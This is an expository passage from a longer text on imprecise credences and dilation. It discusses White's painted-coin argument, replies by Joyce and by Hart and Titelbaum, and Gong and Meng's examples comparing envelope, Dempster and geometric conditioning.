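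Roger White's *Evidential Symmetry and Mushy Credence* (2010) uses another coin to argue against imprecise credences. In a version adapted to the fight, a friend who knows the result takes a fair coin, writes the winner's name on the heads side and the loser's on the tails side, and paints over the heads and tails markings. The friend tosses the coin, and it lands with "boxer" showing. We now know that the coin landed heads if and only if the boxer won, which is also what Gelman's witness told us.

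White says that seeing "boxer" is not evidence about whether the coin fell heads, so heads should stay at 1/2. It is also not evidence about who won, so our opinion about the boxer should not change. But the two opinions must now be equal, so our opinion about the boxer must have been 1/2 all along.

White avoids the contradiction by rejecting the idea that ignorance differs from a probability of 1/2. Dempster conditioning avoids it by keeping heads at 1/2 and changing the boxer's chance of winning from unknown to 1/2. Envelope conditioning keeps the range of probabilities for the boxer winning the same and widens the range for heads.

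Joyce defends the widening and rejects White's claim that seeing "boxer" is irrelevant to heads. For a probability function that gives the boxer probability π of winning, heads has probability π if "boxer" shows and 1−π if "wrestler" shows. Seeing the name is irrelevant only if π is 1/2. The probability of heads ranges from 0 to 1 whichever name shows, but a function that makes heads likely given one name makes it unlikely given the other. White overlooks this link by treating the range as the whole belief.

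This reply seems right about relevance. Casey Hart and Michael Titelbaum strengthened it in 2015 by noting that precise credences lead to the same surprising result. Someone with a credence of 0.9 that the boxer will win must raise their credence in heads to 0.9 on seeing "boxer", although the coin was fair and the friend has revealed nothing about the fight. White's intuition is therefore wrong even when credences are precise.

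Gong and Meng give a medical example in which the widening looks natural. Two similar patients, Oreta and Tang, will receive different treatments, assigned at random. Before the draw, Oreta has an even chance of improving more than Tang. Once we know who gets which treatment, that chance could be anything from 0 to 1, because we have no idea which treatment is better. The original 1/2 came from averaging over the two possible results of the draw, and we now know which one occurred.

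### What dilation costs

Dilation can still lead to odd decisions. Suppose a ticket costs $5 and pays $11 if White's coin fell heads. Before we see which name is showing, heads has probability 1/2 and the ticket has an expected profit of 50 cents. After we see the name, the expected result ranges from a loss of $5 to a profit of $6. A cautious bettor who accepts only bets with a positive expected profit under every compatible function will refuse the ticket. Knowing this in advance, the bettor should be willing to pay almost 50 cents not to look. A Bayesian who gives the boxer a 0.9 chance of winning would rather look first and buy the ticket only if "boxer" shows, which gives an expected profit of $2.45.

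The long run also gives White some support. If friends play this game with many unrelated questions, about half the coins will fall heads, and someone who always bets on heads at even odds will roughly break even. But this holds only if nobody selects the bets. A bookmaker who knows the answers can win every time by offering a bet on heads only when the name showing is wrong. Refusing to bet is a sensible precaution against such an opponent, but it is costly when there isn't one.

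Gong and Meng think the importance of dilation depends on what the numbers are for. If they are prices for bets, a wider range only means refusing more bets, whereas a sure loss is unacceptable. If the range is an estimate of some true probability, the fact that it always widens is troubling.

Envelope conditioning is the rule most prone to dilation, but Dempster conditioning can cause it too. Gong and Meng imagine an election poll that asks people which of two candidates they support and which of two parties they identify with. Forty per cent answer both questions, 20 per cent give only a candidate, 20 per cent give only a party, and 20 per cent answer neither. The answers in each group are evenly spread. Treating the missing answers as nonspecific evidence gives these ranges for one candidate's support:

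| | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Before learning a voter's party | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| After, envelope conditioning | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| After, Dempster conditioning | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| After, geometric rule | 0.33 | 0.67 |

The ranges are the same whichever party the voter names. Gong and Meng prove that whenever learning the answer to a yes-or-no question causes dilation under either Dempster's rule or the geometric rule, it causes contraction under the other. In the poll, the geometric rule makes us more certain about the vote before we hear which party the voter names.

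Arthur Paul Pedersen and Gregory Wheeler argued in 2014 that people find dilation paradoxical because they misjudge which things are independent. An event can't dilate if we know it is independent of what we are about to learn. White's coin is independent of the fight, but we learn which name is showing, and that is independent of heads only for someone who gives the boxer exactly a 1/2 chance of winning. Wheeler's *Moving Beyond Sets of Probabilities*, a comment on Gong and Meng, recommends the theory of lower previsions, which starts from acceptable prices for gambles. He says it avoids all the updating anomalies Gong and Meng discuss except dilation, and that the traditional difficulty with it is that the calculations are complicated.
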